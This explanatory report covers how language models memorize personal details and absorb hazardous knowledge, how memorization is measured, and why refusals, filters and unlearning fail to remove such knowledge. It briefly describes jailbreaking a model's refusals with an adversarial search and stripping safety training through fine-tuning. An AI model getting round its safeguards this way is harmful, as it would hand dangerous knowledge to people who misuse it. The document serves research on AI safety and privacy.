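# Hazardous and Private Knowledge in Language Models, Why They Learn It and Why It Is Hard to Remove

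## What language models learn from web text, and which of it is sensitive or hazardous

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on very large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The web contains information that developers would not choose to teach a model, such as private people's phone numbers and technical material that could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network. Models learn some of both. Removing this knowledge has proved difficult, partly because of how models learn it.

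### How text turns into weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. The model itself consists of weights, also called parameters: numbers, typically billions of them, that fix how the tokens going in determine the probabilities coming out. Everything the model has learned is in those numbers. Before training they are random and the predictions are worthless. In training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and each prediction incurs a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The average penalty over a text of $N$ tokens is the loss:

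$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly at once, and moves on to the next batch of text.

Training on the sentence "The library on Elm Street closes at six" makes the model slightly more likely to predict "six" after the words that precede it. It may also make the model more likely to predict a time of day whenever it sees "closes at". The training procedure does not separate grammar from fact, or the library's hours from a neighbor's phone number, because anything that makes the next token easier to predict lowers the loss. The model stores what it learns in parameters that also affect many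 other predictions, so there is no table row for the library that an engineer could find and delete.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of instructive and specialist writing. Developers then fine-tune the model, running the same procedure briefly on chosen data, to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. One fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

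Commercial models go through the same two stages. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to their *System Card* (2026). Developers clean this material first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtering the data, among other reasons, "to reduce personal information", which still leaves some in.

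It also matters who holds the weights afterwards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter its weights.

### Personal information and hazardous knowledge

Personal information is text that identifies or describes a particular person, such as an email address or a phone number. It usually appears in few documents, sometimes only one. A phone number also cannot be deduced from other information, so a model that completes one correctly, other than by luck, must have memorized it. Memorization means storing a particular training text in a way that lets the model reproduce it.

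Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and computer security. It is spread across thousands of journal articles, manuals and forum posts, most of them written for good reasons, and a model can learn it without being able to recite any of these sources. Most of it is also dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

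Both definitions work reasonably well for typical cases but are awkward to apply to borderline ones. For example, a public official's office address is personal information because it identifies a particular person. But it appears on many pages, and the government published it so that people could write to the official, so deleting it would protect nobody. The case for deleting the official's home address is strong, but a program that searches for street names and postcodes can't tell the two addresses apart. Whether personal information should be deleted depends on who published it and why.

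A textbook chapter on how viruses spread falls outside the definition. Nurses need it, and so would someone planning an attack, but it would not *materially* help the attacker, since any library has it and the hard parts of such a plan lie elsewhere. Other cases are a matter of judgment. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general science to be kept, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell. Red is direct instruction in weapons. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology. They put research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy, in the yellow level. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefit but argue that the general public gains little from wide access to the details, while misuse could do real damage. A small gene-therapy company might draw the line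 elsewhere. In computer security, it is doubtful that a line exists, because the person who repairs a flaw has to understand it about as well as the person who exploits it. Li and colleagues concede that removing such knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

Developers often cannot tell who is asking, though knowing would help. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people may have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of these cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory to study its pandemic potential. Scientists also do such work for legitimate reasons, and Anthropic noted that intent is hard to establish, especially when a sophisticated user hides it.

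### Why withholding the knowledge does not remove it

Developers' own documents from late 2026 leave little doubt that even cheap models have hazardous knowledge. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small high-volume model, as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in that family, including the cheapest, in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. Developers use these classifications to decide on safeguards, which mostly work by withholding hazardous information. The classifications are partly precautionary. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic relied on automated tests alone, without human participants.

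Developers have two main ways to withhold a model's hazardous knowledge from users. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Filters, which developers often call classifiers, are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. OpenAI uses both. Filters leave the model's weights unchanged. Refusal training adjusts the weights to change how the model responds to a request, but the knowledge needed to answer can remain in them.

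Anthropic's models show that blocking a topic doesn't remove a model's knowledge of it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and computer security, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Mythos can help with some of the work that Fable blocks, so the knowledge must be in the weights they share. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 models.

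A filter has advantages for a company that keeps its weights closed. A vetted virologist can still get answers, and the company can correct the filter more easily than it could restore knowledge to a model that has lost it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they caught too many harmless requests, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

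Models do not reliably withhold hazardous knowledge. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before release with prompts sorted into benign, dual-use and high-risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. Users can also get around refusals with specially crafted prompts, known as jailbreaks. Li and colleagues reworded one biology question and one computer-security question until Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model with 34 billion parameters, declined to answer. An automated search for adversarial text then drew out the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps. Two prompts are too few to show how often refusals fail, but they do show that a model can refuse to give an answer that is still stored in its weights.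 *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that refusal alone does not establish that knowledge has been removed.

The problem is worse for models with open weights. A filter runs on the developer's servers, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it off. Refusal training is almost as easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues survey attempts to make safety training withstand further fine-tuning and find that attackers can consistently undo it within several hundred steps or fewer. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so knowledge that is behind a filter today may well be available in a downloadable model next year.

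Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR are another reason to remove personal information from models, because they give people rights to have their data erased. Preventing a model from printing a phone number does not erase the number from the model.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. It requires a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains the knowledge to keep. Xu and colleagues give the classical formulation, in which the forget set $D_f$ is part of the training data $D$, the retain set $D_r$ is the rest, and the ideal result is the model that training on $D_r$ alone would have produced.

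Listing the documents to forget works for a request to erase one person's details, provided somebody can find them. It works badly for hazardous knowledge because nobody can list every text that contributed to a model's grasp of virology, so the forget set can only be a sample of the field. Li and colleagues used biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing, but used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets did not resemble each other. As a result, their models lost introductory virology and computer security along with the targets, since little protects knowledge that the retain set leaves out.

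Checking whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model requires a test, but publishing questions about how to make weapons would itself be hazardous. Li and colleagues instead built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. One question, which a gene therapy student might expect on an exam, asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The first version had 4,157 questions, with 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in computer security and 412 in chemistry. A revised version has 3,668. Development cost more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed those that specialists flagged as sensitive.

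WMDP has become the standard measure of hazardous knowledge in language models. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned into a workable sequence of steps. They also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge in biology, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison for computer security or chemistry.

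O'Brien and colleagues found a cruder flaw in the test: always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, while random guessing among the four choices scores 25%. A model can therefore score well above chance without knowing any virology. The researchers trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public biology questions, just four points above the score from picking the longest answer.

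The flaw also complicates the interpretation of low scores. Unlearning lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, one of Li and colleagues' models, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Even allowing for revisions to the question set, that is far below the longest-answer score. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology could still have picked the longest answer. A result so close to chance suggests, though it does not prove, that the procedure also disrupted how the model handles questions on the subject.

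O'Brien and colleagues responded with two corrected subsets. The first has 868 questions, and they made it by discarding every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The second has 1,076 questions, which the tester gives to the model without the choices. The tester then measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, correcting for the answer's length, so that the model cannot compare the choices or score better by favoring the longest one.

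## Memorization of personal details from single documents

A model that correctly prints a person's email address may have memorized the address during training or worked it out from the person's name. Researchers have often counted both cases as memorization, and much of their disagreement about how many personal details language models hold comes from not separating them.

Suppose Maria Lindqvist works for a firm whose email addresses all have the form firstname.lastname@company. A model trained on a few of her colleagues' addresses can produce hers even if hers was not in the training data. If her address were mq7482@company instead, nobody could derive it from her name, and a model that produced it would almost certainly have memorized it.

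### Definitions of memorization

Under one common definition, a string is *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) take this definition from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They note that a model has to know common words, but that memorization is worrying when *k* is low, as with a name and phone number that appear in only a few documents.

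*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can reproduce a personal detail. In verbatim completion, the model receives the text that came just before the detail in the training document and continues it exactly. In association, the model receives the person's name in a newly written prompt and supplies the detail. In cue-free reproduction, the model gives the detail in response to a general request that names nobody. To get Maria's address, an outsider would need most of the page it was on for verbatim completion, her name for association, and no prior information about her for cue-free reproduction.

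A correct output by any of these routes can still be a guess. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. They define memorization by compression instead:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $H$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text $x$, $\theta$ is a reference model that captures the general patterns in such text, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the model being tested. The difference is the information the tested model holds about $x$ beyond those patterns. Morris and colleagues estimate the lengths from probabilities, since a text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the reference model has learned the firm's convention and gives Maria's address a probability of one half, the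 address takes one bit, and the tested model can have memorized at most one bit of it. The four digits in mq7482 take 13 bits by themselves because no convention predicts them.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition that compares two training runs. It concerns labels, the correct answers that a classifier learns to attach to examples such as photographs:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

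The first term is the probability that a model $h$, trained by the algorithm $A$ on the whole dataset $S$, gives example $x_i$ its label $y_i$. The second is the same probability after training without that example. If the model would give the correct label without having trained on the example, the difference is near zero. Training a language model twice for each email address would take far too much compute, but researchers can approximate the comparison by testing a model on addresses that were never in its training data.

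### Why training stores rare strings

Consider a random ten-digit number. A model that has not stored it can do no better than give each digit a probability of one tenth, and each digit then incurs a penalty of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The whole number costs

$$10 \ln 10 \approx 23.0$$

nats, the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. That is about 33 bits. Once the model has stored the number and gives each digit a probability of 99%, the total falls to 0.1. (A real phone number is slightly cheaper to guess, because the town often gives away the area code.)

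Training also pushes hardest where the model's predictions are worst. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that token, so it is 90 times as large for a random digit, predicted with 10% probability, as for a token predicted with 99% probability. Late in training, when the model predicts most ordinary prose fairly well, its predictions of strings like phone numbers are among those that can still improve the most. A single update is small, though, and later batches of text change the same weights again.

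This accounts for the training loss, but storing a number that never comes up again does nothing for predictions on new text. Feldman nevertheless argues that for many kinds of data, a training method that learned the patterns and left such details out would lose accuracy. In his model, each class consists of many subpopulations, just as photographs of birds include many species seen from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so a dataset of $n$ examples contains many that appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around $1/n$ and will probably turn up again in new data, so storing the label of their one example improves accuracy. Others are so rare that storing it doesn't help. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it can only get the useful labels by storing the useless ones too.

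Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least a fixed amount for every one-off example it fails to fit, and that this amount depends only on how the frequencies are distributed. In one calculation, the *i*-th most common of 50,000 items has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples appear once. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, which errs about 15% of the time when there are ten classes.

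A phone number on a web page is unlabeled content in a training example. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extend the argument from labels to such content. They construct problems, including a simplified version of next-token prediction, in which every sufficiently accurate learner, however it works, must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its one-off examples. This includes details irrelevant to the task, again because the learner cannot tell what will matter. A model that sees a single notice from a village choir cannot know that the rehearsal day will be useful later and the secretary's phone number will not.

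It is less certain how far this applies to real language models. Brown and colleagues say that their problems are deliberately simple, and that treating subpopulations as independent is a significant simplification for natural language. Their theorems also concern what the weights contain, which may be more than anyone can extract. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how well the theoretical need for memorization applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorized rare examples may also be better at combining their features.

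The argument is incomplete for phone numbers. The learner in these proofs cannot distinguish useful details from useless ones, but a developer often can, since a short program can recognize a phone number by its format. The theory explains why models memorize phone numbers during general-purpose training, but does not show that a model would be worse without them.

### How much the weights can hold

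Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random token sequences. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

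Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts and found that models store about 2 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), that figure holds when the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training and drops to 1 bit at 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates roughly 0.8 bits for small models that learn random labels. The models in the three experiments stored different kinds of material under different training conditions, so it isn't surprising that the estimates differ.

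Even the lowest estimate leaves plenty of room for personal details. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a ten-digit number takes up the capacity of about nine parameters, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters could hold about 750 million such numbers if it held nothing else. At 0.8 bits, it could still hold over 160 million. These figures are extrapolations, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most about seven million parameters.

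A language model's weights are far too small to hold all of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. Models they trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models memorized less and relied more on general patterns. A large model therefore stores very little about the average document. How much it stores about an unusual one depends heavily on how often the text recurs.

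### Repetition and the Enron emails

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how repetition affects the memorization of real personal details. They used the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails from the American energy company. A processed version of it is part of the Pile, an open dataset of 383 billion tokens on which several research groups have trained models. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original corpus and the Pile. They then sampled 315,000 outputs from seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, and checked every address and number in the outputs against the list.

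One of the models, GPT-Neo-1.3B, wrote an average of 1,632 different strings in the format of an email address per run of 5,000 prompts, but only 27 of them matched the list of Enron addresses. Nobody could have identified those 27 just by reading the output. Because the list covers only Enron, some of the other strings may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, which used the same model and number of prompts, had reported 245 addresses.

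Across all runs, the models produced 2,934 distinct real values, 1,843 of them email addresses and 1,091 phone numbers. Larger models produced more. In the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, prompts containing no text from any real email yielded 6 real addresses per run at 160 million parameters, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. The share of address-like strings that were real also rose, from 0.3% at 70 million parameters to 4.1% at 1.4 billion.

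Repetition had the clearest effect. Of the 1,806 addresses that appear once in the training data, the models produced 3, or about 1 in 600. Of the 4,422 that appear at least 50 times, they produced 1,191, or more than 1 in 4. The rate changed little between 1 and 13 appearances, then rose steeply. An address can appear that often when, for example, it is in a signature repeated in every message and quoted reply.

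Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a match may come from following a common pattern such as first.last@enron.com. The addresses that recur most probably belong to Enron's own staff and are also the easiest to guess, so the email figures may mix the effects of repetition and guessability. The phone numbers are better evidence because they do not follow from names. The match rate was flat at about 1.5% for numbers that appear between one and five times. Lucky guesses would produce a flat rate, since a guess is as likely to match a rare number as a common one. The rate was 26.3% for numbers that appear at least 46 times, an increase that luck does not explain.

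The obvious remedy is deduplication, or removing repeated documents or passages from the training data. If repetition causes memorization, reducing an address from 50 appearances to one should make it far harder to recover. The figures from Makhlouf and colleagues suggest this benefit, but they did not test it by training a model on deduplicated text. Removing duplicate documents would also miss many of the worst cases, such as a signature at the foot of fifty different emails. To catch it, a developer would have to look for repeated short strings.

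A model can also reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B on 1,000 passages of 100 tokens, each of which appears once in the Pile. They gave the model the first half of each passage, generated 20 continuations and ranked them by probability. With the best settings, the top-ranked continuation matched the second half exactly in 50.7% of cases. The passages come from a benchmark for extraction research, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary text, and some passages may be formulaic enough to predict without memorization. Still, a model given 50 exact tokens of context can reproduce text that would rarely surface in the Enron experiment, where the prompts included little or none of the surrounding text.

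### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile with programs that recognize email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on a network). They checked a sample by hand to estimate how many matches were false alarms. After correcting for these, they estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and roughly 300,000 phone numbers.

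The hand check left Subramani and colleagues with 483 confirmed items. They gave each of six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and had the model continue with its most probable token at every step. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The published percentages imply that the largest model reproduced 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. The number of email addresses reproduced rose from 5 in the smallest model to 35 at 1.4 billion parameters and 42 at 2.8 billion, then stopped rising. Every model reproduced between 2 and 6 phone numbers, with no steady trend by size. Subramani and colleagues state that longer pretraining also increases memorization, but in their results for the largest model, the average similarity between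 its output and the true item stayed flat over the second half of training.

They did not check whether the preceding text revealed the answer, and some of their results suggest that it sometimes did. Among phone numbers written without a country code, the largest model got the area code right in 20% of cases and the remaining digits in 3%. A model can infer an area code from the name of a town. If the 80 tokens before Maria's address include her full name and her employer's website, a correct completion is weak evidence that the model had stored the address.

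Luo and colleagues set out to measure this. They scored each prompt by how much of the answer it already contained:

$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters shared by detail and prompt}}{\text{length of the detail}}$$

The score ignores capitals and punctuation, and for email addresses it averages the scores of the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length. A prompt containing Maria's full name and the firm's name scores 1 for maria.lindqvist@company, but for mq7482@company the part before the @ would score close to 0.

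Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models of the mGPT family on details from web pages in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). Prompts for the email addresses it got right had an average score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only prompts that scored below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighboring extension that differed by a digit or two.

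A model may have stored an address that the prompt also hints at, so a high overlap score does not prove that the model guessed. For a better test, Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further records, removed any whose email address was in the training data, and repeated the experiment. At equal levels of overlap, the models reconstructed details that were absent from the training data about as often as details that were in it. By Feldman's definition, this indicates very little memorization.

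Prompts that gave a person's name recovered even less, with the largest model producing the right email address for 0.06% of them. More than 80% of its correct answers were Gmail addresses, typically formed from the person's name. Only three of the addresses it produced from a name were among those it had completed from the original text. When prompted without cues, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, from 640,000 outputs for each type of detail. Luo and colleagues call this negligible, since it was under 0.3% in both cases and many of the outputs were generic addresses such as those beginning with "info". Some of the phone numbers may be real only by coincidence, since a large enough set of plausible numbers will include some real ones, but the experiment cannot show how many were coincidences.

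| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 560 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Training text | The Pile | mC4, a multilingual web corpus |
| Details tested | 483, checked by hand | About 49,000 email addresses and a similar number of phone numbers |
| Preceding text supplied | Up to 80 tokens | 100 tokens |
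| Control for guessing | None | Overlap score; details absent from training |
| Exact matches, largest model | 19.6% of email addresses, 4.2% of phone numbers | 1.08% of email addresses, 0.23% of phone numbers |

Luo and colleagues' removal of guesses cannot explain the 18-to-1 gap between the two studies, because their 1.08% is the rate before they excluded anything. The studies also differ in their models, corpora and samples. Subramani and colleagues drew at random from everything their programs detected, so an address that appeared a thousand times had a thousand chances of being in the sample. The Enron results show that models reproduce such frequently repeated addresses most. This probably explains part of the gap, though neither study reports how often its items appear in the training data.

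The 13.6% is best read as a measure of exposure. Someone who already has the text leading up to a personal detail in the Pile could get the exact detail from a fairly small model about one time in seven, for items sampled this way. The figure doesn't measure how many of those details the model had stored. Luo and colleagues show that the mGPT models stored very few, and that any count without a control for hints is suspect. Their broader conclusion, that guessing explains previously reported leaks better than memorization does, goes further than their evidence. They repeated one earlier experiment, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the Enron emails. The model reproduced 333 addresses, and the overlap scores were closer together, at 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for incorrect ones.

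More recent work suggests that GPT-J did store a good deal of personal information. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave it 200 tokens of English context from web pages in the Pile. It correctly completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. When they translated the same passages into French, it still wrote a phone number in 1,547 cases but got only 18 right. Names and digits stay the same in translation, so if GPT-J had been copying or adapting a number in the prompt, the French version should have worked nearly as well, even allowing for the model's weaker French. It seems to have needed the original wording, as one would expect if it had stored the passage. Rewording the passages in English also reduced the number of correct email addresses, to between a quarter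 and a third of the original number.

The results for the newer multilingual models in the same experiment are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 328 of the email addresses in English and 210 in French. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to internal representations that the languages share. Guessing the addresses from people's names would produce the same pattern, and they did not control for it. For phone numbers, which cannot be guessed from names, the count fell from 285 in English to 54 in French.

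Makhlouf and colleagues argue that a real person's contact details are exposed whether the model copied them or guessed them. That is true for the person concerned, but the two cases call for different remedies when someone asks a developer to erase their data. A developer can try to delete a stored phone number from the weights. Deleting maria.lindqvist@company would achieve little, because the model could rebuild it from her name and the firm's naming convention. The model learned that convention from many people's addresses, so removing Maria's would leave it in place.

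## Knowledge that no single document states

The firm's email convention is a small example of a pattern that a model can learn from many documents even though none of them states it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call such patterns latent information, and distinguish them from observed information, which appears in the training texts. A developer can search a dataset for observed information and remove it before training, but can't do the same for latent information because no single entry contains it. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a close likeness of him because its training data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

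Knowing facts is also different from being able to do a task. A model might know that yeast gives off gas and that salt slows yeast down, yet fail to work out why a particular loaf came out flat. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe knowledge as typically localized, like a single fact. They say an ability emerges when many pieces of knowledge interact, sometimes across several fields. They therefore consider unlearning much more workable for personal data than for dangerous abilities.

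### French in an English dataset

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French from a dataset that was meant to contain none. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, after removing non-English pages. Surprised that it could still translate a little, they ran a language detector over the data and found about 10 megabytes of French, one part in 4,000. Earlier systems that learned to translate without paired texts had typically used about 500 times as much French. Some of the French in GPT-2's data was in phrases quoted on English pages, such as a remark by someone who hates the word "perfume" and finds "parfum" somewhat better.

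Radford and colleagues measured the translations with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several purpose-built systems, though the best at the time reached 33.5. GPT-2 had seen only a little French, and Radford and colleagues attribute the better score to its strong command of English, the language it was translating into.

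*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this result as evidence that models can learn abilities from short passages inside otherwise unrelated documents, which a filter that accepts or rejects whole pages will miss. That seems right, but GPT-2 did not have to infer much, because even a short French phrase printed beside its English translation teaches some French directly. The score of 5 is also poor, so although the filter let some French through, the model could barely write it.

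### Inferring a fact from indirect clues

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between a well-known city and a hidden city, identified by a label such as "City 50337". The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. So that no single statement would reveal a hidden city, the researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometers of it and added noise to the distances. They trained each model on 25,225 statements, 5,045 for each hidden city.

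The researchers then asked the models which city each label stood for. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food, which the fine-tuning data never mentioned. They assigned a probability of 57% to the correct local food when the other options were foods from neighboring countries.

The fine-tuned models seem to have identified the cities during training, rather than recalling a few distances when asked and working out the answer then. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the statements directly into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, without letting it write out any reasoning. That model did worse than the fine-tuned ones.

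Four other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the models trained on individual tosses of biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence, so a few documents could not have been enough. The models' answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. In another task, the models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs and could often write down the rule connecting them, even an unusual one such as $x + 883$, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. GPT-4, the larger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

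Treutlein and colleagues present the hidden city as an analogy for a dangerous fact that a developer has cut from the training data. The analogy is loose. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, and the models had thousands, all under one numeric label. The models also already knew Paris well. The fine-tuning data hid only the link between Paris and its label, whereas a developer who removes a hazardous fact removes the thing the model would have to recognize. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage this where safety was at stake, because the inferences would be far more complex. But they were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

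Later experiments have found models inferring other things that their training data doesn't state. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to pick the riskier of two options and could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts how training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. These habits and self-descriptions are much simpler than a laboratory method. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a kind of inference that may matter more for filtering, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to make sense of examples it sees later. If models do this well, a hint that slips past a filter could teach more to a model that already has broad knowledge than to one that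 has little.

### The composition argument

The strongest argument against removal does not require a model to infer anything during training. It runs as follows:

1. A hazardous ability consists of facts that are each benign.
2. A useful model must keep those facts.
3. A capable model can combine them.
4. So removing the hazardous text does not remove the ability.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses animals to illustrate how a removed concept can be rebuilt from what remains. Its basic facts, or "axioms", are having ears, eyes and a tail, being big, being striped, and galloping. Its "theorems" are concepts built from these. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If tigers are forbidden and a developer removes the concept perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped",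 and deleting the last two would ruin its knowledge of zebras. A user can then reintroduce the concept of a tiger by mentioning a big striped cat.

Better unlearning methods would not stop a model from deducing forbidden knowledge from other things it knows. Shumailov and colleagues point out that even a model that never saw any text about tigers would still have the concepts needed to piece together what a tiger is. Bogen and colleagues give a more realistic case. A high school chemistry course contains enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but nobody would want a general-purpose model that knew no high school chemistry.

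If facts A and B together imply C, a developer who wants to remove C from a model has few options. Removing A or B damages everything else that depends on it, and making the model worse at reasoning damages far more. The developer could try to block that one inference, but would have to know about it in advance. Barez and colleagues say that checking an unlearned model requires considering how the remaining knowledge might combine. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so a tester could check only a small fraction of the combinations.

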